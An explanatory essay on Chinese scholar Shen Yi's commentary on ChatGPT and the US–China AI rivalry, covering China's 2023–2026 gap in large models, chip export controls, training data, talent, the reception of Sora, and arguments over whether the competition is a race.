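# Shen Yi on ChatGPT, generative AI and the US–China AI race

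## Who Shen Yi is and how ChatGPT was received in China

Shen Yi (沈逸) is a professor of international politics at Fudan University in Shanghai. He studies how information technology affects security and international relations, and he comments on these subjects in the Chinese press and on video. ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, fell within his field. It was a commercial product, but Chinese researchers and companies were soon asking why it had come from the United States rather than China.

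### Career and research fields

An undated Fudan University profile lists Shen Yi's research fields as information technology and international security, national information security strategy, and the links between information technology, media and diplomacy. His interest in the United States dates back to at least 2009. On 13 October that year, as a young staff member with a doctorate, he led a seminar on information security as a "non-traditional" factor in US–China strategic relations, according to Fudan's research bulletin, *科研简报* (2009).

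By May 2017 Shen was an associate professor and headed the university's centre for cyberspace governance. That month, according to the programme in Shanghai Forum's *后移交时代的全球网络空间治理新模式* (2017), he chaired a session on how to run the internet's address system after the US government gave up its oversight. By July 2020 he was a full professor and also directed Fudan's research base for international cyberspace governance, a post he still held in July 2026. An undated English biography from PubAffairs Bruxelles also lists a BRICS study centre at Fudan, a non-resident post at the China Cyberspace Institute and a directorship in a national cybersecurity association. All of this is political science and policy work, and Shen does not build AI systems, so his authority on AI is that of a scholar who studies states.

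### What ChatGPT was and how it worked

Generative AI systems produce text, images, video or code in response to a request. *ChatGPT及生成式人工智能现状及未来发展方向* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2023), a survey from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, contrasts them with older "discriminative" machine learning. A discriminative model estimates the probability of a label given some data, such as the probability that a photograph shows a cat. A generative model estimates how the data are distributed, so it can produce new examples.

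ChatGPT ran on a large model (大模型, the usual Chinese term for a very large neural network trained on broad data and used for many tasks). Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Xu Yingjin, a philosopher at Fudan, described the training to Chinese academics as a sequence of steps, but warned that OpenAI had withheld much of the technical detail. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct fragment more probable. In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to sample requests and the model trains on those. People then compare several answers to the same request, and a separate "reward model" learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The developers adjust the language model towards answers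 that score well, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Zhang and colleagues also considered in-context learning a key technique. A user can include a few worked examples in the request, and the model will follow their pattern without any change to its parameters.

On 8 February 2023 the Shanghai daily Xinmin Evening News (2023) explained ChatGPT differently, telling readers that its core was an optimised algorithm for quickly finding the best answer in a massive database. This was wrong. The ChatGPT of 2022 composed each answer from patterns stored in its parameters rather than looking it up, which is why it could be fluent and wrong at once. The mistake mattered because a reader who pictured a database would also conclude that a rival needed little more than a bigger collection of documents.

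A rival needed compute, training data and talent. Compute (算力) is processing capacity, mostly from specialised chips. The amount of calculation in pre-training grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text, so a developer short of chips has to train a smaller model, use less text or wait longer. General-purpose capacity is a poor substitute. An AI expert quoted in *China Has Large-Scale But Weak AI Computing Power, Experts Say* (Jin, 2023) said that China had the advantage of scale but lagged the United States in computing power suited to AI. Peking University's *关于我国人工智能发展现状的分析和建议*, a note on the state of Chinese AI, describes compute as the shortfall that China could not easily make good in the short term, because of chips. The United States had restricted chip sales to China in October 2022.

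Training data was a different kind of constraint, because a model can learn only the patterns in its text, and people have to clean that text and label parts of it. The Peking University note treated this as solvable, since China had plenty of both data and labour. Some early evidence also suggested that a Chinese model would need less Chinese text than expected. Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in February 2023 that models trained almost exclusively on English instructions had learned to follow instructions in other languages too, and that "we still don't know why". ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, reproduced the remark in its round-up of Chinese reactions.

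Qiu Xipeng's group in the computer science school at Fudan, Shen's own university, had just seen something similar. Shortly before the Lunar New Year, the group was testing MOSS, a ChatGPT-like model. According to Fudan University's *复旦团队发布MOSS模型，研究成果将开源* (2023), the doctoral student Sun Tianxiang typed a question in Chinese and got a correct answer in English. Chinese made up less than 0.1 per cent of the training data. This is one anecdote from the model's developers, but it fits what Leike had noticed on a larger scale.

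The Peking University note identified talent as the hardest constraint and described top people who had mastered both the algorithms and the engineering as scarce. Chinese AI was strong in computer vision but weaker in language processing and reinforcement learning, the two specialities that ChatGPT combined. 01.me's blog post *What is hindering domestic teams from researching products like ChatGPT* (December 2022) argued that American firms also had a financial advantage, because they could spread development costs over larger markets and so could pay developers more and fund long-term research. This reasoning is plausible for big companies but explains less about OpenAI, which was still a small organisation when it built the model.

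### The reaction of early 2023

The original barrier to using ChatGPT in mainland China and Hong Kong was that OpenAI did not offer it there. Gordon (2023), in *ChatGPT is a salvo in a growing generative A.I. ‘arms race’*, wrote from Hong Kong on 17 January that he had not been able to try it. Pekingnology's *Chinese views on ChatGPT and Baidu's upcoming alternative* noted that people in the mainland could get round the restriction and that some used the chatbot every day. It also relayed a Nikkei Asia report that Chinese regulators had told Tencent, Alibaba and other large companies not to provide access, but said it could not confirm this.

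Chinese companies saw an open market. Hu (2023), who lectured on ChatGPT through Sichuan University's library that March, listed the main announcements. On 7 February Baidu, which runs China's leading search engine, said it would soon release a conversational system called Wenxin Yiyan (文心一言, "Ernie Bot" in English). Alibaba confirmed on 8 February that it was testing a chatbot internally. Reports that Tencent had set up a project team appeared on 27 February.

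Wenhui Bao (2023), another Shanghai daily, surveyed the field on 26 February and found the industry somewhat unprepared. JD, Huawei and NetEase had confirmed their own projects. Baidu planned to open its system to the public in March and build the first version into its search service, while Alibaba seemed likely to combine its model with DingTalk, its office software. NetEase's education arm was considering spoken-language tutoring and essay marking. The speech-recognition company iFlytek said it had started work in December 2022 and promised a first use in its learning devices by May. These were statements of intent, and several came from firms that had reason to sound ready, given their share price or customers. Qiu's university team was quicker. It released MOSS on 20 February, and the news was soon among the most-discussed topics on Weibo, China's main microblogging site.

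The intentions did turn into models. A year after ChatGPT's release, Shen Qiusha (2023), a Wenhui Bao reporter not to be confused with Shen Yi, counted more than 100 large models in China and wrote of a "battle of a hundred models". She reported that "busy" was the word she heard most often from the people working on them.

People in China openly disagreed about whether ChatGPT was a breakthrough. Zhang Cheng, who chaired the information management department at Fudan's business school, told a Chinese news portal that the technology behind it was not new. The Institute of Chinese Studies (2024), a Delhi research centre, later published his comment in English translation. Xu Yingjin developed the case more fully in *“常人”“自欺”与聊天软件* (2023). He argued that ChatGPT combined the long-familiar chatbot with deep learning, and that its partial success came from "brute" investment in human-written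 text, not from any real scientific innovation. He also tried the software on fictional dialogue and concluded that it could imitate how characters usually talk but could not render their inner conflicts. He objected partly on moral grounds, arguing that a machine built on what everyone already says would mechanically reproduce received opinion and make it easier for people to deceive themselves.

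Jing Jiwu, a professor at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, doubted ChatGPT's commercial value. In comments that Tsinghua University republished, he said it had very limited applications, perhaps including improving search, and warned investors against pouring in money and inflating a bubble. Few people seem to have listened, given the hundred models that existed that November.

Others were impressed by what the system could do. Zhang Xiangyu, who led basic research at the AI company Megvii, told Wenhui Bao that he had used it daily since its release and paid more attention to its logic than to its knowledge. He found that it kept track of meaning over many turns of conversation and handled chains of reasoning, both far better than he had expected. A technical survey, *浅析ChatGPT* (2023), called ChatGPT a milestone that could rank among the greatest achievements in computing,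 but not "strong" AI. The philosopher Wang Xingfu, a colleague of Xu's at Fudan, went furthest, describing it in *后人类纪文明的到来与 ChatGPT 的终极之问* (2023) as undoubtedly a great technical breakthrough because it had brought artificial intelligence into natural language, the medium on which human civilisation rests.

The two camps were mostly answering different questions. Xu and Zhang Cheng asked whether ChatGPT contained a new principle, and they had a reasonable argument that it did not, since next-word prediction and neural networks were both years old. Zhang Xiangyu and Wang Xingfu asked whether it could do new things, and evidence from daily use supported their view that it could. The distinction mattered for China's prospects because, if no secret principle lay behind ChatGPT, Chinese teams could hope to reproduce it with enough chips, text and skilled people. If scale itself produced the new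 abilities, a shortage of any of these would hold them back. Wang Jinlin, also a Fudan philosopher, called the quarrel a "war of the gods" in *诸神之战* (2023) and noted that OpenAI had introduced ChatGPT modestly, as a system that converses, answers follow-up questions, admits mistakes and turns down improper requests.

Some reactions were closer to Shen Yi's own subject. In a piece summarised by ChinaTalk, Zhou Baohua, vice-dean of Fudan's journalism school, argued that detecting machine-written text would not be enough to stop a flood of false information. *A Reshaped World*, a Huaqiao University paper translated by the Washington think tank CSIS, treated leadership in AI as a factor in how power would be distributed among states, through technical standards, productivity and control of information.

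### Shen Yi's own record

No remark by Shen Yi on ChatGPT dated to the months after its release has been found. This is weak evidence that he kept silent, because video commentary often circulates without a transcript. Nor has it been firmly confirmed that he wrote for the news and commentary site Guancha (观察者网) or that he had a video series titled 逸语道破. Guancha covered ChatGPT early, with a long article on 15 February 2023 about how to meet the ChatGPT "hurricane" and hold it to account. The English version, *Encountering ChatGPT “Hurricane”* (2024), shows that the article is by Wang Kaiwen, so its arguments are not Shen's.

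His signed articles are the most dependable source for his views, since each has a byline, an outlet and a date. The one that bears most directly on AI predates ChatGPT by more than two years. *安全隐私 治理绩效 AI时代各国如何取舍*, which Xinmin Evening News printed on 23 July 2020, discusses how countries weigh security and privacy against effective government in the age of AI. He wrote it in response to the coronavirus pandemic, which he thought the world could not control without coordinated effort backed by AI and big data. But he wrote that technical invention offers only the possibility of governing better, and that people, and the sovereign states through which they organise effective action, remain decisive. The article shows how he thought about technology in general but can't be taken as his judgement of ChatGPT.

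Shen's later signed article, *以共商共建共享作答时代之问*, appeared in the newspaper of China's political advisory body on 28 July 2026. It lists AI governance, climate change and public health among the problems that no country can escape alone. The article explains a speech by Xi Jinping and stays close to official language, so it is better evidence of what Shen is willing to endorse publicly than of how he reasons.

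The heading of *The Strategic Game among Major Powers and the Cyberspace Security Situation* (September 2020) introduces Shen as an "up主", Chinese internet slang for someone who posts videos or other content online. In November 2025, Amanda Yee interviewed him in English about China's AI industry and its plans for narrowing the digital divide, for BreakThrough News' video *China's $84 Billion AI Boom*. The recording is direct evidence of his views at that date, but BreakThrough News wrote the promotional text and the title, including the $84 billion figure.

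Shen's dated statement closest to ChatGPT's release is an interview with CGTN, China's state broadcaster for foreign audiences, which Fudan publicised on 17 July 2023. CGTN asked him to comment on instructions Xi had just issued to officials at a cybersecurity meeting in Beijing. According to Fudan Development Institute's *沈逸教授接受CGTN采访谈中国网络空间治理* (2023), he said that China needed to develop its information and communications industry and its digital economy, which he called one of the most important engines of the economy, and that balancing security with development was vital to the country's cybersecurity. The institute quotes him in Chinese beside an English account of the broadcast, so one version is presumably a translation and the exact wording is less reliable than the substance. The Chinese quotation does not mention ChatGPT or large models, but it shows that in mid-2023 he wanted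 China to build its digital industries quickly and regarded security as part of the same task.

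## The 2023 debate over China's lag in large models

In his known statements from 2023, Shen Yi did not say whether China had fallen behind in large models, by how much or why, and he proposed no remedy for shortages of compute, training data or talent. He came closest in his July interview with CGTN, where he argued for developing and protecting the digital industries at the same time. In his 2026 newspaper article, he listed rising protectionism and a widening development divide among the world's troubles, but this is too general to count as a view on chips or models.

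Others in China answered the question directly, for a practical reason. OpenAI kept its main model closed and sold access through an API, which let customers send requests to the company's computers. Huang Minlie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, argued in comments translated by ChinaTalk that China could not easily use such a model and must have its own. "It's already a bottleneck, so why aren't we doing it?" he asked.

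### The size of the gap

Estimates of China's lag in 2023 ran from several months to three years, partly because people were comparing different things. Qiu Xipeng, whose group at Fudan built the chatbot MOSS, compared products. In Liu Xiaojie's *China-Made LLMs Lag Far Behind ChatGPT, Industry Sources Say* (Yicai, 2023), he said Chinese models were similar to ChatGPT as chatbots but fell short as productivity tools, and would not reach the same level for months. Liu also reported an industry view that Chinese models were one to two generations behind OpenAI, including in knowledge and learning ability.

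A lag of "one to two generations" could mean a few months or nearly three years, because OpenAI took about two and a half years to get from GPT-3 to ChatGPT but less than four months from ChatGPT to GPT-4.

In 2023, The Economist compared the two countries' capacity in an article that BlockTempo excerpted in Chinese. It used charts of research papers, AI systems, computing power and chip hardware, and put China two to three years behind. It attributed the lag to shortages of training data, chips and talent, but expected each shortage to have its own solution and the final gap to be modest. It thought America's lasting advantage was skill at applying new technology and spreading it through the economy.

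Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, took nearly the opposite view of applications, arguing in the Global Times interview feature *发展人工智能，中美各有什么“长短板”* (2023) that Chinese companies' core strength was that they already had settings in which to use the models. That strength was mostly potential then. In June, Lin Zhijia wrote in *"Chinese-Style" OpenAI's "Crazy" 200 Days* (2023) that Chinese language models had got no further than launch events and were not yet commercially usable.

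Sun Maosong, executive vice director of Tsinghua's AI institute, told Jin Yezi for *Basic Scientific Breakthroughs Are Key to LLM Development, AI Expert Says* (2023) that ChatGPT had widened the gap when it appeared. He said six months of pursuit had narrowed it somewhat, but without a qualitative change. Sun thought only breakthroughs in basic science would settle the matter, for China and everyone else.

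China narrowed the gap faster than the longer estimates implied. In January 2025 the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on its V3 model of the previous month. Jindra (2025) recounts in *Who Will Dominate AI* that DeepSeek shook financial markets worldwide and that its app overtook ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free app in Apple's US store. The Fudan philosopher Wang Xingfu, in *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思* (2025), attributed the effect to high performance, low cost and free, open release. He added that Chinese cloud platforms and government systems had already begun to use the models. Downloads and share prices are a better measure of surprise than of ability, but researchers and businesspeople also came to estimate China's lag at a matter of months.

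By 2026, estimates of China's lag depended heavily on the test used. In *同题异解* (2026), the journalist Qiu Bing reported that the best American and Chinese models were only about 2.7 percentage points apart in overall evaluations as of March. Qiu was relaying someone else's figure, and a difference in test scores does not convert directly into time. He added that China remained constrained in advanced chips, core software and global cloud services. Huang Ping centred his July column, *中美AI差距仍在扩大* (2026), on that objection, arguing that the gap was still widening and that a smaller difference between models did not make the wider competition even.

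Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who had led post-training of open models at the Allen Institute for AI, toured Chinese laboratories in April 2026. The published account of his interview with Silicon Valley 101, *美国AI研究员的中国之旅* (2026), puts the American lead over China at five to six months in one place and six to nine in another. Lambert thought the lead was larger in real use than on standard benchmarks, and he expected the commonly accepted estimate to grow over the following year, possibly to twelve months. He ranked China first in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. He thought the United States had lost the lead in these models in the summer of 2025, and that the strongest now came from two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Zhipu.

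The first results after his forecast bear him out. The testing firm Artificial Analysis revised its model index at the end of October 2026, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks, harder reasoning and more unpublished questions. Qi Ruifeng, an AI entrepreneur, in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (2026), set out the new scores:

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 |
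| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 62 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 47 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, ranked twelfth, the highest of any Chinese model. It had ranked fourth in the world on the previous version of the index. Its abilities had not changed, so the fall shows how much a headline gap depends on the choice of tasks. Kimi's 18-point gap with the leader also can't be compared with the 2.7-point gap in March, because the scales differ.

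Qi nevertheless considered the new index fairer. He argued that a model's worth now depends on whether it can complete complex programming tasks, work alone for long periods as an agent and solve hard scientific problems, and that older benchmarks may have concealed weaknesses in these areas. In May 2023, Qiu Xipeng had similarly observed that Chinese models could hold a conversation about as well as ChatGPT but lagged as tools for work.

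Qi asked whether the wider gap only reflected the timing of releases, which one ranking can't rule out, but he suspected a more lasting cause. Chinese developers had gained from distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and American companies were now trying to prevent it. He also pointed to recursive self-improvement, using AI systems to build better ones, which would favour whoever already had the best systems. The second idea is his conjecture, though it would explain why a lead could start growing again after two years of shrinking.

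### Compute and the export controls

The Peking University note on the state of Chinese AI listed five ingredients of progress: algorithms, compute, engineering, data and market. It described China's market as a huge advantage, but by the end of 2023 the weakness in compute was visible across the industry. Che, in *OpenAI's ChatGPT took the AI world by storm a year ago*, reported that a lack of advanced chips was holding back China's many competing large models.

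The chip shortage was largely a result of American policy. Cai Cuihong, a specialist in US–China technology relations at Fudan, traced that policy in Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). Donald Trump's first administration acted against particular companies and transactions, for example by putting the telecoms company Huawei on a trade blacklist. The Biden administration targeted the whole process by which China could develop advanced AI. In October 2022 it restricted sales of advanced computing chips and chip-making equipment, and in 2024, as Cai noted, it extended the restrictions to high-bandwidth memory, more equipment and software tools.

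A simple formula shows where each measure has its effect. The time needed to train a model is roughly

T = C / (n × s × u)

where C is the total number of calculations, n the number of chips, s the top speed of each chip and u the fraction of that speed the system achieves in practice. A developer with a quarter as many chips, each half as fast, needs eight times as long to train the same model.

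In practice the 2022 rules mainly reduced u. They barred only chips that combined high speed with fast links to other chips. Link speed affects u because the thousands of chips used in training must keep exchanging results, and slower links mean more idle time. In response, the American chipmaker Nvidia made versions for China, such as the H800, that had slower links but kept essentially the full speed of the originals for AI calculations. In October 2023 the US government rewrote the thresholds so that slower links no longer exempted a chip. The new rules covered the H800 and limited s directly.

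High-bandwidth memory sits beside the processor and feeds it data, so a chip without enough of it spends time idle. China's own chip designers need this memory too. The limits on manufacturing equipment make it harder for Chinese factories to mass-produce substitutes.

Under these controls, DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, the chips with slower links, and used only a fraction of the model's parameters for each word fragment, which reduced C. Qi credits the company with coming very close to the American leaders through better algorithms, model design and efficiency, despite having much less compute. The result is evidence against any claim that the controls made a competitive Chinese model impossible. It is weaker evidence of what DeepSeek could have done with more and faster chips. American developers can also copy efficiency methods once a rival publishes them.

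Trump partly loosened the chip controls on 9 December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 processor to China if 25 per cent of the sales revenue went to the US government. In a January 2026 commentary for Fortune China, Boris Babic reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren and others had accused Trump of selling out national security. He also cited Chris Miller, author of *Chip War*, who believes that the controls significantly slowed the growth of China's chip-making capacity.

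The shortage persisted. When Lambert visited in April 2026, most of the teams he met trained on Nvidia chips, while Huawei's were good enough only for inference, or running a finished model. Chinese teams still had far less total compute than the leading American companies, so they had less room to try new designs that might fail. He told Silicon Valley 101 that Huawei would need several years to match Nvidia in training chips, though American bans were pushing it to expand and improve faster.

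China has tried to make its own chips and to need fewer of them. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) describes strong incentives for Chinese policymakers to build a self-reliant semiconductor supply chain and to cut costs through more efficient computing. Cai expected further American pressure to lead Chinese developers to stop chasing America's closed models and compete through the worldwide use of open ones, a side effect that Washington fears. Open release can win users, but it does not supply the chips for the next training run. The 2023 judgement that China's lag in compute would be hard to fix quickly has held up well.

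### Training data

Opinion was more divided on data. Liu's sources said that securing it was one of two obstacles to catching up, and the Economist also listed data among China's shortages. The Peking University note, however, described the problem as solvable, and the early test of MOSS suggested that a shortage of Chinese text need not be decisive.

Zhou Hongyi told the Global Times that OpenAI had apparently needed only about 100,000 questions to get from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, whereas many companies had used several million with disappointing results. He guessed that this was OpenAI's most important secret. His number was hearsay from a competitor, but if it was roughly right, choosing and writing good examples mattered more than collecting many of them, and cheap labelling would not be enough for China to catch up.

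Lambert's observations three years later support that reading. He found that the United States had a mature industry that employed highly skilled workers to produce training data, and China had no equivalent. This data let American developers improve their models in specialist fields. They could also see where their closed models succeeded and failed, because people used them on the developers' computers. Lambert thought this had made American models easier to work with in programming and similar tasks. A company that gives away its weights gets much less of this information, since many users run the model on their own machines.

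The Peking University note was therefore right that China could gather and clean enough text, as the models of 2025 and 2026 show. But it did not predict how important expert-made examples and records of real work would become. Models need both for the long practical tasks on which Kimi now trails.

### Talent and money

The Peking University note described talent as the main obstacle and traced China's relative weakness in language processing partly to subject matter. It argued that computer vision has no regional boundaries, so Chinese researchers had stayed close to the international forefront. This had made them strong in deep learning, whose breakthrough came from vision, but they had no such head start in language processing. The author advised anticipating the next breakthrough after language models and training people for it early.

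Others thought skilled people also needed someone willing to back them. In *China's ChatGPT quandary the result of a lack of vision*, Jiang quotes a Chinese Academy of Sciences researcher who attributed China's position partly to a lack of visionary leaders and funding. Liu's sources also named money as an obstacle. Zhou wanted to ask OpenAI's founders why they had persisted after the market's cool response to the first two GPT models.

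China's supply of AI researchers now looks much better than the note suggested. Qiu Bing reported that about 38 per cent of the world's top AI researchers in 2024 had taken their first degree in China, while about 59 per cent worked for American institutions. He was also passing on figures compiled by others, and any such share depends on who counts as "top". The two figures do not establish a brain drain, because they add up to 97 per cent and so the two groups need not, in principle, overlap. Measuring the drain would require the share of Chinese-educated researchers who work in America. The figures do support Qiu's milder conclusion that China trains many leading researchers while the United States employs most of the world's, and that China needs workplaces that keep people and reward original work.

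Lambert saw part of that change under way. Researchers in their early twenties were working on the core of major projects, and the laboratories had closer ties to universities, especially Tsinghua, than their American counterparts did. He thought these young teams were quick because they had no habits from older methods, and he described China as an efficient fast follower. While compute is short, it is harder to judge whether these teams can also lead, because original designs require many failed experiments and each one uses chips.

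| Claim | 2023 evidence | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China is behind in large models | Estimates from months to three years; Sun saw some narrowing but no qualitative change | Close on some tests in March; Kimi K3.1 Pro 18 points behind the leader on the revised index |
| Compute is the hardest shortage to repair quickly | The Peking University note and Che both pointed to chips | Largely borne out: Lambert found most training still on Nvidia chips, though DeepSeek did much with less |
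| Training data holds China back | Liu's sources and the Economist agreed; the Peking University note thought it solvable | Enough text for strong models; weaker supply of expert-made data and user feedback |
| Top talent is scarce | The Peking University note called it the main problem | About 38% of top researchers took first degrees in China and 59% worked for US institutions in 2024, according to Qiu Bing |

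## The 2024 debate over Sora and the idea of an AI race

OpenAI announced Sora, a model that generates videos of up to a minute from written descriptions, on 15 February 2024. One of its introductory clips showed a woman in a red dress walking down a neon-lit Tokyo street. Most earlier systems managed three or four seconds, according to the Shanghai magazine 新民周刊 (2024), and Google's VideoPoet had excited the industry two months earlier by reaching ten. The magazine attributed the old limit to the difficulty of predicting what should happen next in a scene. Sora kept the woman recognisable throughout, although her steps looked distorted in a few frames.

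Sora starts from random visual noise and removes it over many steps, guided by the user's request. It treats a clip as many small blocks, each covering a patch of the picture for a moment, and relates each block to others from earlier and later in the clip. This helps keep a face or a street consistent, but it takes a lot of compute, which China was short of.

### Sora's reception in China

Chinese business leaders were excited and worried. In *Chinese entrepreneurs express awe and fear of OpenAI's Sora text-to-video generator*, Feng reported fears that American sanctions would stop China from keeping up, but also a view that China was less far behind in video than in other areas of AI. An index of 49 related Chinese companies rose 11.9 per cent on one Monday. Investors evidently expected Chinese firms to make money from the technology, though not necessarily to match it.

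Sora also weakened a common expectation in China that the country's vast quantity of data would give it an advantage. Feng and Jiang reported in *OpenAI's Sora pours 'cold water' on China's AI dreams* that the quality of data had proved critical. Shan (2024) wrote in *Sora's Surge* that China was also held back by shortages of computing power, trouble keeping talented people and a setting that did little to encourage original breakthroughs.

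At China's annual political meetings that March, Xu Jiuping, a Sichuan University professor and member of the national advisory body, told the Global Times that China was more than a year behind. He thought it had a large market, plenty of talent and usable cloud computing, but urged people to face the gaps in funding and top researchers. According to figures in the interview, AI companies in the United States raised $70 billion in venture investment in 2023, compared with $15 billion for those in China. Americans held 57.3 per cent of the places on a 2022 list of influential AI scholars, compared with 11.6 per cent for China. These figures measure resources, so they can't confirm his estimate of how far behind China was.

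Some people doubted that China's usual way of catching up would work again. In a debate translated in ChinaTalk's *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?*, the computer scientist Zhang Hongjiang warned against assuming that past success in applications would carry over to a new technology. Li Hang replied that a small model built for one task could match GPT-4 at that task and cost less. Zhang countered that ChatGPT had killed off all kinds of translation software. They disagreed about what China needed to catch up with, since if Li was right, a country could do good business without the best general model.

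In *Sora引发的媒介革命*, He Jing and Dong Junya (2024) took Sora as proof of a weakness in innovation. They recommended technological self-reliance, safeguards on content and a search for fields where China could overtake. They treated Sora as a matter of national standing and wanted China to have more say in international technology.

Sora showed that OpenAI was ahead in early 2024, but on 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut the product down. *After the Wave* (2026), from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, attributed the decision to running costs, competition and changed priorities.

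### Shen Yi's account of the rivalry

No comment by Shen Yi on Sora is known. He did write a passage about ChatGPT within three months of its release, though the rest of his record might suggest he was silent that winter. The passage appears in his long article on world order, *构建数字时代的国际政治经济新秩序* ("Building a new international political and economic order for the digital age"), from the second half of February 2023. It is also his fullest known account of the rivalry with the United States.

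Shen wrote that ChatGPT gave the world its first concrete sense of what AI might achieve in practice. He attributed this to algorithms, very large models and enough money for software, hardware and people. He expected a new version of "machines eating people" and a wider digital divide if companies went on using such inventions only to maximise profit and efficiency, but thought the inventions could serve the common good if used for sustainable development. He conceded that companies led in innovation but thought the strategies and policies of dominant states would decide its effects, much as he had argued about AI and the pandemic in 2020.

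Shen described the US–China relationship as both fiercely competitive and interdependent. He argued that production is so entangled across borders that the United States cannot cut China off completely and can only apply pressure at the points it controls. He saw Washington's shift from full decoupling to the "small yard, high fence" policy, which restricts fewer technologies more tightly, as an admission of this.

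Shen does not use the term "AI race", but he accepts that the United States and China are strategic competitors and holds Washington responsible for making technology a matter of security. In his account, American policymakers feared losing their supply of East Asian chips and a strategic foothold in the region, so they turned an economic and technological dispute into a political and security one. International relations scholars call this securitisation, a term Shen and his doctoral student Mo Fei had already applied to American chip policy in a report. Sinification, a newsletter that translates Chinese policy debate, introduced the report to English readers. Shen also has a personal stake in this policy. According to the newsletter, he has described being interrogated by the FBI and losing his American visa in 2018.

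Several of his factual claims need qualifying. He wrote in early 2023 that most American efforts to preserve dominance had met serious setbacks or were heading for failure. This was premature, since Chinese laboratories still lacked chips three years later. He also predicted, more carefully, that cutting off a competitor creates real pressure at first, but that the United States loses its leverage if the competitor then makes a technological leap. That prediction has held up better, and DeepSeek's efficient models partly fit the description. The same article praised China for not answering each American restriction with one of its own, but within months China had barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips made by the American company Micron and had put export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips.

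Shen's policy advice was to keep the essentials of the digital economy, including the chip supply chain, out of the strategic contest and not to treat them as "symbols" of final victory. This is the closest he comes to rejecting the idea of a race, and it implies that leading in chips or models would not amount to winning. He expected the real competition to be a long one over the principles of international order, whose legitimacy would depend on how many countries took part. By that reasoning, China would succeed by winning broad support for the rules it prefers.

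He thought communication between the two governments was useful. He credited the Biden administration with trying to keep minimal crisis channels open, but complained that its assurances often remained verbal. He also presented China's proposals for governing technology as better than America's. For Shen, then, talks can serve both countries' interest in avoiding conflict while they still compete over the rules for technology.

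### The idea of a race

The best argument for the race view is that AI can change the balance of power before a slower state has time to respond. A lead in models could bring faster research, better weapons and intelligence, and control over the standards that other countries adopt. Brundage and Werner (2025) want an agreement between the two governments, but they accept in *America First Meets Safety First* that both are pursuing logical economic and geopolitical aims. According to Babic, Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, argues that export controls should slow China so that the United States wins.

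Some Chinese commentators think the stakes are just as high. Gao Zhikai, an international affairs commentator, told Guancha in July 2026 that China's ability to play its part in AI would determine whether it could survive in the coming years and decades. He accused Washington of "AI bullying" and of using the technology for military purposes, though he thought the two countries could still cooperate. If leaders hold a similar view of the stakes, telling them that "race" is a poor metaphor will not change their incentives.

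The two countries' goals have only partly overlapped. In Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, Huang Ping contrasted China's quick adoption of practical applications with America's pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work. He thought resilience might matter more to the rivalry than breakthroughs. Both countries can succeed if they want different things. By September 2026, however, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu were also talking publicly about AGI, which made the contrast less sharp.

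Babic's objection concerns gains and losses. A duel, in his account, involves a resource that the rivals cannot share and that neither can easily keep from the other, so they compete to reach it first. He illustrates this with the film *Rebel Without a Cause*, in which two drivers race towards a cliff. Much of AI does not fit this definition. Publishing a model's weights lets another country use them without taking them away from anyone, and advanced chips, though scarce, can be withheld by Washington. Li Yan, of a Chinese state think tank, reports that nearly 200 American start-ups wrote to their government in July 2026 to oppose limits on using Chinese open models. Those companies clearly thought they gained from China's progress. Military advantage is different, because one side's improvement can directly reduce the other's security.

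Qi Haotian of Peking University classifies relationships between states over AI by how great the risks are and how easily people can identify them. He distinguishes four types: regulation and prevention, joint development, racing and confrontation, and cautious isolation. Two states can have more than one type of relationship at a time. This classification describes the US–China relationship better than a single label does, though states may disagree about how dangerous an application is and therefore about which type applies.

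A security dilemma might lead to a race even if neither government wanted one. Chips and large models have both civilian and military uses, so American officials cannot be sure what China will do with them and restrict sales as a precaution. Chinese officials see the restrictions as an attempt to hold their country back and put more effort into domestic chips. American officials take that effort as confirmation of the threat and widen the restrictions, which gives China a stronger reason to become self-sufficient.

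American policy partly fits this pattern. Cai Cuihong told Guancha in August 2026 that the first Trump administration and the Biden administration had progressively widened the restrictions, and that the second Trump administration then extended the contest to whole industries and to diplomacy. She said all three regarded China as America's most important strategic competitor in AI. Chinese developers had been chasing America's closed models, so competing has meant depending on American work as well as American chips. Pressure from Washington gives China a reason to reduce both kinds of dependence.

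The dilemma is a weaker explanation if one side wants dominance for its own sake. Trump said in July 2025 that the United States had started the AI race and would win it. His defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a plan for an "AI-first" military in early 2026 and spoke of increasing American dominance. Reassurance can do much less to restrain an ambitious rival than to calm a frightened one. Commercial interests also make claims about the race harder to judge. World Geostrategic Insights asked Zeng Jinghan, a scholar of Chinese AI policy, about a prediction by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that China would win. Nvidia stood to earn more if Washington relaxed its export controls.

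Whether haste makes a state less careful depends on what it thinks it would lose by waiting. Suppose q is the chance that waiting hands the lead to the rival, and L is the resulting loss. Hurrying adds a chance r of a serious accident that would cost the state D. A government that weighs only these costs will hurry when

q × L > r × D

An essay published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes an extreme case in which the first state to build AGI gains a permanent advantage. L is then so large that almost any accident risk seems acceptable. The essay calls this the "suicide region", where both governments know that the technology is unsafe but each fears the other's success more. An accident could also harm both countries, so a government that counts only the damage to itself will take more risk than the two would accept together.

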